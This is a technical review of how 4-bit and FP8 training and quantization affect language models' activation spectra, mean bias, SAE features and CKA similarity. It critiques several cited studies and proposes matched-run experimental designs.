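| Model | Loss: BF16 | Loss: plain NVFP4 | Loss: Metis | Average score: BF16 | Average score: plain NVFP4 | Average score: Metis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 130 million | 3.23 | 3.32 | 3.20 | 41.4 | 40.8 | 41.5 |
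| GPT-2, 1.1 billion | 3.09 | 3.22 | 3.01 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 2.44 | 2.53 | 2.45 | 51.1 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

Metis closes most of the gap with BF16 in the Llama model and beats BF16 in both GPT-2 models. More accurate rounding can't explain the second result, since perfectly reproducing BF16 training would only match BF16. Yang and colleagues suggest that the split reduces interference between groups of features, but they did not measure features. A simpler explanation may be that Metis computes separate gradients for U, S, V and R. Adam's steps depend on how a network is parametrized, so this could change training even without rounding. A BF16 run with the same split would distinguish between these explanations.

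In the Llama model, the split mattered most for gradients. The loss rose from 2.45 to 2.51 when the gradients were left unsplit, to 2.47 when only the weights were, and to 2.46 when only the activations were. The benchmark scores for this comparison are unreliable because the row for the full method repeats the BF16 scores from the main results.

### Mean bias: a direction that all tokens share

A largely overlapping team later described the strongest direction in the activations more simply, as almost exactly the average activation vector (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*).

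Let X be an activation matrix with one row for each of l tokens, and let μ be the average row. Every token's vector is then μ plus a remainder of its own. The strength of the shared part is

R = ‖μ‖ / √(average squared length of the rows),

which is 0 if the vectors average out to nothing and 1 if they are all identical. Cao and colleagues followed this ratio in Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters. It generally rose during training, mostly in the early and middle layers. In one deep layer late in training, the cosine similarity between μ and the leading singular vector v₁ was close to 0.99. Nearly all tokens had a positive component along μ, whereas along the second singular vector the signs were mixed.

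The shared mean also explains many of the outliers. Early in training, the largest 0.1% of activations were due mostly to the individual remainders. By late training, the mean accounted for about 95% of the squared size of a typical outlier in deep layers. Shifting the mean can make large values far more common. If the values in one coordinate follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, about two in a billion exceed 6 in absolute value when the mean is 0, but more than 2% do when the mean is 4.

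This fits the identity of He and colleagues, which implies that tokens with similar vectors must produce either outliers or strong correlations between coordinates. Cao and colleagues describe mean bias as a structural property of language-model activations and do not claim that 4-bit rounding creates it.

#### Removing the mean before rounding

The Averis method subtracts the mean μ from every row, rounds μ and the remainders separately, and adds the two results after the multiplication. The mean stays in the network, so the method does not test whether a model could do without it. Unlike Metis, Averis adds no parameters, and in exact arithmetic it would leave training unchanged.

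Cao and colleagues compared it with plain NVFP4 and with a Hadamard rotation, again in simulation. They trained the smaller model on 100 billion tokens and the larger on 50 billion. The larger is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, of which it uses 1.5 billion per token. The 4-bit models also ran in NVFP4 during the benchmark tests.

| Model | Method | Loss | Gap to BF16 | Average score |
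|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | BF16 | 2.780 | – | 51.03 |
| 0.6 billion | Plain NVFP4 | 2.855 | 2.70% | 49.77 |
| 0.6 billion | Hadamard | 2.837 | 2.05% | 50.05 |
| 0.6 billion | Averis | 2.813 | 1.19% | 50.14 |
| 0.6 billion | Averis and Hadamard | 2.806 | 0.94% | 50.30 |
| 7 billion | BF16 | 2.824 | – | 56.93 |
| 7 billion | Plain NVFP4 | 2.853 | 1.03% | 55.56 |
| 7 billion | Hadamard | 2.855 | 1.10% | 55.45 |
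| 7 billion | Averis | 2.847 | 0.81% | 56.22 |

In the smaller model, removing the mean more than halved the loss gap. Little else changed, so this is fairly direct evidence that the shared direction was making rounding worse. In the larger model, the loss improved by only 0.006, which may be within the variation between runs.

Gradients have a much weaker shared mean. Subtracting it lowered their rounding error only from 13.6% to 13.5%, so Averis does little for the matrices where Yang and colleagues found splitting most useful.

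### Does rounding flatten the spectrum?

Huang and colleagues make the stronger claim that 4-bit rounding necessarily raises the stable rank, an effect they call spectral flattening, and that this leads to "representational collapse" during training.

The proof assumes that the k-th most common token has a probability proportional to k^(−α), with α above 1, and that the tokens' embedding vectors have length 1 and are nearly orthogonal. Common tokens then produce strong directions, and the k-th singular value of the data falls in proportion to k^(−α/2) before levelling off. The proof also assumes that rounding errors are independent and zero on average. Such errors add about the same amount of noise in every direction, which lifts the weak singular values relative to the strong ones and raises the stable rank.

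This is a reasonable account of random noise, but the proof does not establish it for NVFP4:

- It treats the format as evenly spaced levels with one scale factor for the whole matrix, and NVFP4 has neither.
- It limits how much each singular value can change, then concludes that the weak ones grow. A limit on the size of a change doesn't determine its direction.
- Tokens inside a trained network are not almost at right angles if they share a strong mean, as Cao and colleagues found.

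The stable rank can also fall. Suppose a diagonal matrix has diagonal entries 100, 10 and 1 that share one NVFP4 scale factor. The 100 becomes 6, and the 10 becomes 0.6, which rounds to 0.5. The 1 becomes 0.06, which rounds to zero. After rescaling, the singular values are 100, 8.3 and 0, and the stable rank has fallen from 1.010 to 1.007. The errors depend on the entries themselves, so they are not random noise.

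The theory is also of little use for rare words, because it links singular values to token probabilities only to within an error of about 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. For GPT-2's 768 coordinates, this error is about 0.036, more than the probability of almost any token. Below a certain rank, the proof also treats the directions as equivalent to white noise, even before rounding. So the theorem does not support the claim that these directions carry fine distinctions of meaning.

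#### The measured rise from 2.52 to 2.71

In the feedforward blocks of the 124-million-parameter model, rounding to NVFP4 raised the stable rank from 2.52 to 2.71. Huang and colleagues also rounded the weights of five other models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The stable rank rose in most layers but not all, so the increase is common but not the strict rule that the theorem states.

The paper's description of the GPT-2 measurement contradicts the theorem. The paper reports distortions of 0.02 to 0.05 for the strongest 30% of singular values and up to 0.18 for the weakest, but states that the strong ones were disproportionately distorted and the weak ones relatively well preserved. If the numbers are relative errors, as the paper's definition implies, the weak ones were distorted more, which agrees with the theorem and with the 1/σᵢ pattern in the weights. A caption instead describes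 the numbers as the ratio of rounded to original singular values. In that case, rounding would have almost erased the strongest directions, which the other measurements make very implausible.

Different changes in the spectrum could produce the same rise in stable rank. The strongest singular value could have shrunk by 3.6% while the sum of all squared singular values stayed the same, or the strongest could have stayed the same while the sum of the others' squares grew by 12.5%. Only the second case matches the theory, in which noise lifts the weak directions.

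### The claim of representational collapse

Huang and colleagues then trained the small GPT-2 model in BF16 and in simulated NVFP4. Over the first ten steps, the stable rank was higher in NVFP4, as they had predicted. It fell between steps 50 and 100, and at step 100 it was 1.00 in NVFP4 and 1.08 in BF16. They interpret this as a collapse into a few dominant directions that eliminates the structure needed to encode meaning.

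The measured difference is real, but both values are close to the minimum of 1. A stable rank of 1.08 means that a single direction holds about 93% of the total squared size, so the BF16 model's spectrum is already highly concentrated. The stable rank would fall from 1.08 to the 4-bit model's 1.00 if the strongest direction grew a little more than fourfold and all the others stayed the same, so the lower value doesn't show that the 4-bit model lost anything.

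Mean bias could produce such growth. If the matrices are activations, their stable rank can be at most 1/R², where R² is the shared mean's fraction of the total squared size. A mean that holds 93% of the squared size therefore limits the stable rank to about 1.08, however much the tokens differ in the remaining directions. Subtracting the mean before calculating the stable rank would show whether those directions had weakened. Huang and colleagues did not report this test, and their evidence for collapse consists of spectra and does not include a matching failure in the model's predictions.

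The run is also very short. Its 100 steps, each with 1,280 sequences of 1,024 tokens, cover about 130 million tokens, and the learning rate was still rising during the first 20 steps. Yang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model of almost the same size in plain simulated NVFP4 on more than 700 times as many tokens. Its final loss was 3.32, clearly worse than the 3.23 reached in BF16, but training did not collapse. Both of Cao and colleagues' plain NVFP4 runs also finished normally, and NVIDIA has trained much larger models in NVFP4 on trillions of tokens.

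These runs show that 4-bit training does not always cause collapse, but the short experiment may still be right about its own recipe. All of the runs used stochastic rounding for gradients, which Huang and colleagues do not list among their settings, and NVIDIA added further safeguards. A 4-bit recipe without such measures may well damage the spectrum early in training.

### Do weak directions carry rare features?

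Yang and colleagues associate weak directions with rare signals, and Huang and colleagues associate them with subtle features needed for complex reasoning. If they are right, a 4-bit model could handle common text normally but do worse with unusual words, facts or contexts, with little effect on its average loss. Neither group identified such a feature and followed it through rounding or training.

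A rare feature produces a direction with a small singular value in an activation matrix, mostly because it is active on few tokens. In a matrix covering a million tokens, a feature of strength 10 that is active on 100 of them has a singular value of about 10 × √100 = 100. A feature of the same strength that is active on half the tokens has a singular value of about 7,000.

The spectrum can therefore exaggerate the damage, and a weak singular value in the activations is poor evidence that rounding has erased a feature. Suppose rounding adds an error of about 0.1 along the rare feature's direction on every token. Over a million tokens, these errors add up to 0.1 × √1,000,000 = 100, as much as the feature contributes, so its direction seems indistinguishable from noise. But on the 100 tokens where the feature is active, the error is only 1% of its strength, and the next layer could still read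 it easily.

Weight matrices are different because a direction with a small singular value in them responds weakly to every input. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) tested whether these directions are useful by setting groups of singular values to zero in trained transformers. Removing the largest values did the most harm. But in the feedforward blocks' up and down projections, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing tenths from the middle of the spectrum.

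This is good evidence that some weak directions matter. It doesn't show that they carry rare features, since perplexity doesn't measure which predictions got worse. Deleting a direction is also a much larger change than rounding it.

Low precision could most plausibly cause a lasting loss of features by rounding gradients. A rare feature contributes to the gradient only in the few batches where it appears, and 4-bit rounding might obscure that contribution with noise or set it to zero. The network would then learn the feature late or not at all. Splitting gradients helps greatly in Metis, which is consistent with this explanation, but Yang and colleagues measured only loss and benchmark scores. A direct test would have to compare individual features in matched models.

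### What changes in FP8

FP8 rounding errors are much smaller. Numbers well within E4M3's range typically have an error of roughly 2.5%, about a fifth of the 13.6% that Cao and colleagues measured for gradients in NVFP4. If 4-bit rounding produced an error matrix with an operator norm of 0.5, FP8 might therefore produce one with a norm of about 0.1. Singular values of 100, 10 and 1 could then change by at most 0.1%, 1% and 10%, respectively. Weak directions are still the most vulnerable, but FP8 should preserve many that would be lost to rounding error in NVFP4.

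In the first draft of *Metis*, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with weights, activations and gradients in the FP8 format E4M3 matched or slightly surpassed an FP32 baseline in loss and benchmark scores. That version of the method also changed the learning rates of individual directions and penalized very large and very small weights, so the result does not isolate the effect of the format.

DeepSeek-R1, one of the released models that Yang and colleagues examined, comes from the FP8-trained DeepSeek-V3. Its singular-value curve bent after the first 2.4% of values, compared with 1.9% to 2.2% for three Qwen models. FP8 training evidently did not give it an unusual spectrum by this crude measure, but the models differ in so many other ways that a modest effect of the format would not show.

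Researchers have also used the largest singular values to choose scale factors for FP8. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) covers attention scores in E4M3, which overflow if the scale factor is wrong. Scale factors based on earlier steps fail when a developer loads a trained model, because the software has no history for its weights. The paper's method instead predicts the range of the scores from the singular values of the combined query and key matrix. Up to a constant factor, a score cannot exceed the largest singular value times the lengths of the two token vectors. A score reaches that limit only if both vectors align perfectly with the leading singular vectors, which is extremely unlikely in high dimensions, so the scale factor can allow for a smaller range. The paper addresses stability and does not test whether FP8 changes what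 the weak directions represent.

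## Comparing features and layers across precisions

A layer's spectrum or kurtosis describes its activations as a whole, so a network could lose a feature without noticeably changing either. Several researchers have compared individual features or whole layers at different precisions. Some rounded a finished 16-bit model, and others used rounded weights while distilling or fine-tuning one. In both cases the model had already learned most of its features, so the results are only indirect evidence about FP8 pretraining.

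### Tracking features through post-training quantization

Features are easiest to compare when one model is a rounded copy of the other. The two models' activations share the same coordinates, so a researcher can apply the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) to both and check whether each feature is still active on the same tokens. Duan (2026) did this with Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*.

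Duan took SAEs that other researchers had trained on the original models and kept them fixed. The procedure had four steps:

1. Run the 16-bit model on a text and record the strength of every SAE feature at every token. The text had 200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma.
2. Round the weights of the attention and feedforward blocks to integers, with one scale factor for each output of a matrix. INT8 has 127 levels on either side of zero, INT6 has 31 and INT4 has 7.
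3. Run the rounded model on the same tokens and record the feature strengths again.
4. For each feature, calculate the correlation between the two lists of strengths.

Duan counted only features that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens in the 16-bit model. A feature "survived" if its correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5.

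| Format | Pythia: perplexity | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Gemma: perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | 0% | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| INT7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | 0% | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| INT6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | 1.0% | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| INT5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | 12.6% | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| INT4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | 37.7% | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

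Comparing the 16-bit Pythia model with itself gave a correlation of 1 for every active feature, so the procedure itself adds no differences.

To see what these correlations mean, suppose that rounding adds independent random noise to a feature's strength. If the strength normally varies with standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation n, the correlation is

c = s / √(s² + n²).

The correlation falls to 0.9 when the noise is about 48% as large as the feature's own variation, and to 0.5 when it is about 1.7 times as large, so even a surviving feature can be fairly noisy. In INT8, the median correlation was 0.992 in Pythia and 0.971 in Gemma, which corresponds to noise roughly 13% and 25% as large as the feature's variation.

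The survival rates also depend on the threshold. For Pythia in INT6, a threshold of 0.8 would raise the rate from 62% to 80%, and a threshold of 0.95 would lower it to 44%. Most features that fail at this precision are still present in degraded form.

The depth of the layer matters even more. The Pythia figures in the table come from the output of the fifth of six layers. At the output of the third layer, 99.95% of active features survived INT6 and 94.7% survived INT5. Rounding errors accumulate across layers, so the same format can look almost harmless or quite destructive depending on which layer the SAE is applied to.

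#### What the integer results suggest about FP8

Duan did not test FP8, but we can estimate its effect by comparing rounding errors. In Gemma, the relative rounding error of the weights averaged 1.2% in INT8, 2.4% in INT7 and 4.9% in INT6. In E4M3, it would average about 2.2% if the scale factors kept nearly all the weights within the format's normal range. If damage depends mainly on error size, rounding these weights to E4M3 would affect features about as much as INT7 did, and somewhat more than 80% of features would survive at the layers in the table.

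This estimate applies only to post-training quantization of the weights. FP8 training also rounds the activations, which Duan did not quantize, but the network can adapt to the rounding as it trains.

#### Perplexity and feature damage

Duan's main claim is that perplexity can hide feature damage. In Gemma, rounding to INT7 lowered perplexity by 5.6% even though 18.7% of the active features degraded. The drop recurred in five random subsets of the text, so it wasn't an accident of sampling. In a second test with longer contexts, both INT7 and INT6 lowered perplexity.

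The Gemma baseline looks suspicious, though. In the main test, the unrounded model had a perplexity of 459, compared with 68 for the far smaller Pythia. Gemma's different tokenizer and shorter contexts are unlikely to explain a gap that large, and even with longer contexts its perplexity was 46. Gemma apparently did not work normally in this set-up, and a random disturbance is more likely to help a model that predicts badly. The improvement at INT7 is therefore weak evidence about how a properly running model would behave.

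The Pythia results are less dramatic but easier to trust. In INT8, Pythia's loss rose by 0.24% and 1.7% of its active features degraded. That loss increase is close to the 0.25% margin that DeepSeek's FP8 test runs stayed within. In INT7, the loss rose by 0.53% and 13.7% of active features degraded. A small increase in loss can therefore accompany changes in many features, at least when the rounding happens after training.

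It is less clear how much the degraded features matter to the model. Duan measured correlations and did not test whether the changes affect the model's behavior. He names that test as the next step. He also cites earlier research on pruning (deleting weights) in which a feature's survival did not reliably predict how much the model depended on it.

#### Which features survive

Duan could predict from the 16-bit model alone which features would survive INT6. The predictor used four statistics for each feature: rarity, average strength, peak strength and the ratio of peak to average. Given one feature that survived and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 92% of the time in Pythia and 97% in Gemma.

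Peak strength was the best single predictor of survival. In Pythia, 13% of the features in the lowest quarter by peak strength survived, compared with 96% in the highest quarter. In Gemma, the figures were 5% and 92%. The noise formula predicts this pattern, since the same amount of noise does less harm to a strong feature.

In both models, however, the more often a feature was active, the more likely it was to fail. This seems to contradict the concern, raised by Yang and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, that low precision mainly harms rare signals. It fits the argument that a rare feature can have a small singular value and still be easy to read.

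But the experiment left out features active on less than 0.1% of tokens. This cutoff excluded 56% of the features in Gemma's SAE and 83% of those in Pythia's, some of which may never be active at all. So the result covers fairly common and moderately rare features, and the dispute is largely about rarer ones.

#### Pruning damages the same features

Duan also compared rounding with pruning. He set the smallest 17.5% of weights in Pythia and 16.25% in Gemma to zero, fractions chosen to raise perplexity about as much as INT6 did. In Pythia, 61.0% of the active features survived, almost the same as with INT6. In Gemma, 38.6% survived, compared with 51.3% with INT6, though pruning also raised Gemma's perplexity slightly more than INT6 did.

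Rounding and pruning harmed nearly the same features. Duan divided the number of features that failed under both methods by the number that failed under at least one, and got 0.86 in Pythia and 0.79 in Gemma. If the failures were unrelated, the ratios would be about 0.24 and 0.37. The measured ratios imply that about 94% of the Pythia features that failed under rounding also failed under pruning, and that almost all of them did in Gemma.

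Deleting weights and rounding them are different operations, so this overlap suggests that some features are fragile under almost any disturbance of the weights. In FP8 research, a list of weakened features would therefore not by itself show that rounding was the cause, because some other difference between two models could weaken the same features.

### Whether an SAE still works on a compressed model

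A quite different impression comes from *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong of two newer Google models, Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters. The author rounded their weights to 8 and 4 bits after training and applied SAEs trained on the BF16 versions. The test was how well each SAE could reconstruct the residual stream, measured by the fraction of variance it missed:

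| Model | BF16 | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.0035 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.0042 | 0.0041 | 0.0044 |

The SAE's reconstruction error hardly changed, even at 4 bits, where the models' losses rose by 2.0% and 2.7%. Rounding did change the activations, by 1.1 to 1.9 times the SAE's error on the original model.

These results don't contradict Duan's, because an SAE can reconstruct a slightly altered vector by changing the feature strengths, and the same features don't have to be active. Variance is also a poor measure of the effect on weak features. The SAE's error and the change from rounding are each something like 1% of the variance or less, which matters little for the dominant features but could exceed the entire contribution of a weak one. Duan acknowledges that reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient for identifying features, and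 says the next step is to compare individual features.

The 4-bit format, NF4, also differs from Duan's INT4. NF4's levels are unevenly spaced to suit typical weight distributions, and the software gives small blocks of weights their own scale factors. This better rounding method could explain some of the difference between the two studies.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, asked whether a compressed model needs a new SAE. They compressed GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B by pruning rather than rounding, removing half of the weights in the attention and feedforward blocks. An SAE trained on the original model worked about as well on the pruned model as one trained on the pruned model itself.

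One test on Gemma replaced the output of an attention layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well this preserved the model's predictions, with 1 as the best score. The old SAE scored 0.852 and the new one 0.824. Apparently the directions that an SAE finds in the original model remain useful after a fairly drastic change to the weights. Like the Gemma 3 results, these scores are for the SAE as a whole and don't show which features became weaker.

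### Distillation into NVFP4

Post-training quantization changes the weights only once. *Quantization-aware distillation* further trains a rounded copy of the teacher model, called the student, with the rounding in place. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Output Matching* that this training can make the student's layers less similar to the teacher's, even as the student's benchmark scores improve.

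They compared layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the activations of the teacher and the student on the same tokens, with one row per token and with each column's average subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. There is a simpler way to think of it: take the dot product of every pair of tokens in the teacher, do the same in the student, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists. CKA is 1 if the lists are proportional. Rotating one network's activations leaves the dot products unchanged, so it doesn't affect the score.

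The teachers were Nemotron 3 Nano, which was pretrained in BF16, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. The students used NVFP4 in most of their matrix multiplications and trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. In a third version, Tu and colleagues added a penalty for low CKA to the training objective.

| Model | Version | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Average CKA | Last-layer CKA |
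|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | BF16 teacher | 89.1 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Rounded only | 85.0 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 0.993 | 0.983 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Output matching | 87.9 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 0.958 | 0.740 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | With CKA penalty | 88.3 | 72.7 | 70.3 | 0.994 | 0.985 |
| Qwen3-4B | BF16 teacher | 79.6 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Rounded only | 62.9 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
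| Qwen3-4B | Output matching | 68.5 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B | With CKA penalty | 72.3 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Rounding to 4 bits barely changed CKA in either model. Nearly all the drift came from the training that followed, and it extended beyond the last layer. In Nemotron, average CKA across the other 51 of the 52 layers compared fell by about 0.03.

The table gives mixed support for Tu and colleagues' view that preserving the teacher's internal geometry is important for reasoning and coding. The models that were only rounded are much closer to their teachers than the models trained on output matching, yet they score lower or the same on every benchmark, so similarity to the teacher is not a measure of quality. The penalty raises all three of Qwen's scores, by 1.6 to 3.8 points. Nemotron's gains are 0.4, 0 and 1.4 points, which may be noise.

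#### Was it the objective or the format?

Tu and colleagues offer two explanations for the drift. The first is that matching the outputs doesn't constrain the intermediate layers, so the student can produce the same outputs through different internal computations. The second is that 4-bit numbers limit what a network can represent, which favours simpler internal structure.

The results count against the second explanation. The student trained with the CKA penalty used the same 4-bit format, and its layers ended up about as close to the teacher's as they had been before training. The penalty didn't hinder output matching, since the Qwen student reached a set level of agreement after 4,350 steps with it and 4,500 without it. So an NVFP4 student could keep the teacher's geometry while learning to match its outputs.

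The format could still have started the drift. Rounding introduces errors in the student's outputs, and training changes the weights to correct them. Separating the format from the objective requires a BF16 student as a control, which Tu and colleagues do not report. The obvious control, an exact BF16 copy of the teacher, wouldn't work well. Its outputs would already match, so in exact arithmetic it would have nothing to learn and would never move. (In practice, rounding errors can still make it drift, as Barron and colleagues found.)

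A more informative control would be a BF16 student whose weights contain random noise as large as the NVFP4 rounding errors. If output matching made this student drift just as far, the 4-bit format would matter only because it introduces initial errors of that size.

The last-layer value of 0.740 may also overstate how much the student's representations changed. A transformer normalizes each token's vector before it calculates the logits, so the vector's length doesn't affect the student's predictions. But rescaling the vectors changes CKA unless they are all scaled by the same factor, and CKA gives long vectors far more weight than short ones. A few tokens with very long vectors could therefore cause much of the drop. Recalculating CKA after the normalization step would show whether they do.

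### Fine-tuning with a 4-bit base model

Low precision can also be present during fine-tuning. QLoRA, a popular way to save memory, rounds a model's weights to 4 bits and keeps them fixed, training only small added matrices, called adapters, in a wider format. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) compared QLoRA with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. The study used 14 models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, that process sequences of amino acids instead of words. The researchers fine-tuned each model to predict properties such as a protein's brightness or solubility, with three random seeds per method.

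CKA between the two versions of a model was usually close to 1 in the early layers and lower in the middle and late ones. However, the Profluent-E1 models stayed close to 1 through most of their depth, and in Ankh Base the early and middle layers diverged before the last ones converged again.

Zeisler and colleagues also tested how well each layer grouped proteins by the property in question. For each protein, they found the ten others with the most similar activations and predicted its value from their values. The QLoRA models generally scored lower, most noticeably in the late layers, but the scores rose and fell at similar depths in both versions.

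This experiment can't show that the 4-bit weights caused these differences, because QLoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, also uses adapters, which restrict how the weights can change. Zeisler and colleagues did not test adapters on an unrounded model, which would have separated the effects of rounding and adapters. For the larger models, they also had to use a learning rate about ten times lower for full fine-tuning than for QLoRA.

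One result suggests that rounding isn't the main cause. In the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 model, the two versions remained nearly identical in every layer after fine-tuning on solubility, but clearly diverged on two other tasks. The base model had the same 4-bit weights each time. If rounding alone changed the layers much, we would expect the versions to diverge on solubility too.

Zeisler and colleagues also rounded five protein-generating models to 4 bits without further training. The generated proteins had almost the same predicted structures as before. The researchers compared next-token probabilities for four of the models, and those of ProteinGLM shifted considerably, most of all where the original model had been confident. As with Duan's features, an aggregate measure of the output barely reflected the change.

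### Attention after reinforcement learning in "FP8"

There is one reported comparison of FP8 and BF16 that covers a language model's internals after training, in Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026). Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for 200 steps in each format and measured how much its attention patterns had changed.

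A head's attention weights can be treated as probabilities, so KL divergence can measure how much they change. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical. Its average over all heads was 0.000219 for FP8 and 0.000222 for BF16. Verma concludes that attention drifts similarly in FP8 and BF16 training.

This result is weaker than it seems. In these runs, the model had learned its features long before the software rounded its weights to FP8. The software did this once, when it loaded the model, and converted the weights back to a wider format for each multiplication. The measure also captures only how far each model moved. Two models can move equally far in different directions, and ruling this out would require comparing their attention patterns directly.

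The similar attention drift in the two models does little to show that they are alike inside. On a set of 30 competition problems, the model answered 46% correctly before reinforcement learning, 35% after training with FP8 weights and 22% after training in BF16. Verma repeated the test only two or three times per model, and the FP8 model's scores varied a lot, so the gap between the formats may be due to chance. The BF16 model's decline is clearer, as its accuracy fell by about half although its attention hardly changed. Verma calls measurements of this kind of drift a poor predictor of lost ability.

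### Matched models trained from scratch

The most direct test would be to train two models from scratch, one in FP8 and one in BF16, and compare their features, probes, circuits or CKA scores. A search of arXiv found no published comparison of this kind, but it consisted of only two queries, one on FP8 and BF16 pretraining compared by CKA, probes or SAEs and the other on quantization and interpretability. It did not cover conference sites, blogs or company reports, so such a study could well exist.

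Suitable pairs of models certainly do. The table lists some of them, along with pairs in other formats for which researchers measured something internal.

| Source | Formats | Parameters and training tokens | Comparison between the formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | FP8 and BF16 | 7 and 13 billion, 100 billion tokens | Loss, benchmarks |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | FP8 and BF16 | 16 and 230 billion, about 1 trillion tokens | Loss |
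| Fishman and colleagues | FP8 and BF16 | 7 billion, up to 2 trillion tokens | Perplexity, benchmarks |
| *CurveFP* | FP8 and BF16 | 128 million, 3 billion tokens | Perplexity, benchmarks |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | FP16 and BF16 | 6 billion, up to 75,000 steps | Weight norms, int8 rounding error |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | NVFP4 and BF16 | Smaller design, 1 trillion tokens | Zero weight gradients |
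| Huang and colleagues | NVFP4 and BF16 | 124 million, about 130 million tokens | Stable rank |

Internal measurements exist for 4-bit and 16-bit training, but the FP8 pairs in the table were compared on their predictions. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned models in both formats on instructions and on human preferences, they again compared losses and test scores.

The models in *CurveFP* are well suited to a first comparison. Each FP8 model started from the same weights as its BF16 counterpart and was trained on the same tokens in the same order, with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule. Both kept their master weights and optimizer states in FP32. There are three such pairs, so researchers could also compare the three BF16 models with each other to measure how much ordinary runs differ. Besides average loss, the evaluation includes BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical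 sentences to slightly altered ungrammatical ones. The BLiMP results could help researchers choose which features to look for.

Their main drawback is that the models trained on few tokens. In de Varda and colleagues' comparison, coordinates gained most of their special role after about 20 times as many. Fishman and colleagues trained their models for far longer, but their published results include no repeated runs to show how much results normally vary.

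Duan's method would not carry over directly to any of these pairs. Two separately trained networks can represent the same feature in different directions, even if they start from the same weights, so an SAE trained on one may identify the other's features incorrectly. For a narrower comparison, researchers could run a single FP8-trained model once with FP8 arithmetic and once in BF16, as *CurveFP* did for perplexity, and use a frozen SAE to compare its features between the two runs. Any change would then come from rounding while the model runs.

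## Detecting a difference caused by training precision

To find out whether FP8 changes what a network learns, researchers would have to train the same model several times in FP8 and several times in BF16. One model in each format is not enough, because two BF16 models also differ from each other. They would also need a measure that responds to the kind of change they suspect.

### Matched runs in both formats

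As in *CurveFP*, each FP8 run would have a BF16 counterpart with the same initial weights, data order and training settings. Only the rounding in the linear layers would differ. The researchers would repeat each pair with several seeds, and ideally with a second learning rate in case the first suits only one format.

Suppose a BF16 model and an FP8 model have a CKA of 0.94 in some layer, while two BF16 models with different seeds have a CKA of 0.95. The gap of 0.01 means little until we know how much CKA varies between pairs of BF16 models. Training four BF16 models with different seeds gives six pairs to compare. If their scores range from 0.93 to 0.96, a score of 0.94 is ordinary, but if all six lie between 0.949 and 0.951, it is unusual and the format is a plausible cause.

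Several FP8 runs would also show what kind of difference it is. These are hypothetical averages:

| BF16 with BF16 | FP8 with FP8 | BF16 with FP8 | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | CKA shows no effect of the format |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | FP8 runs vary more, but not in a common direction |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | FP8 runs share a difference from BF16 runs |

With only the two scores of 0.94 and 0.95, we could not tell these cases apart.

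Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, show how much such a baseline matters. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-1.7B several times with different seeds. Using an SAE trained on the original model, they recorded which features in layer 14 were active together with which features in layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest connections. They measured the distance between two models as the fraction of their combined connections that the models did not share. This distance was 0.057 to 0.061 between the original and the fine-tuned models, and 0.034 to 0.038 between pairs of fine-tuned models. Changing only the seed therefore moved the connections more than half as far as fine-tuning did, which the researchers could not have known from a single fine-tuned model.

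#### How many runs are enough

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on such evidence, which applies to comparing one FP8 run with k BF16 runs. If the format had no effect, each of the k + 1 runs would be equally likely to differ most from the others. Even an enormous difference therefore can't guarantee a p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if the format had no effect) below 1/(k + 1). Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 would take 19 BF16 runs.

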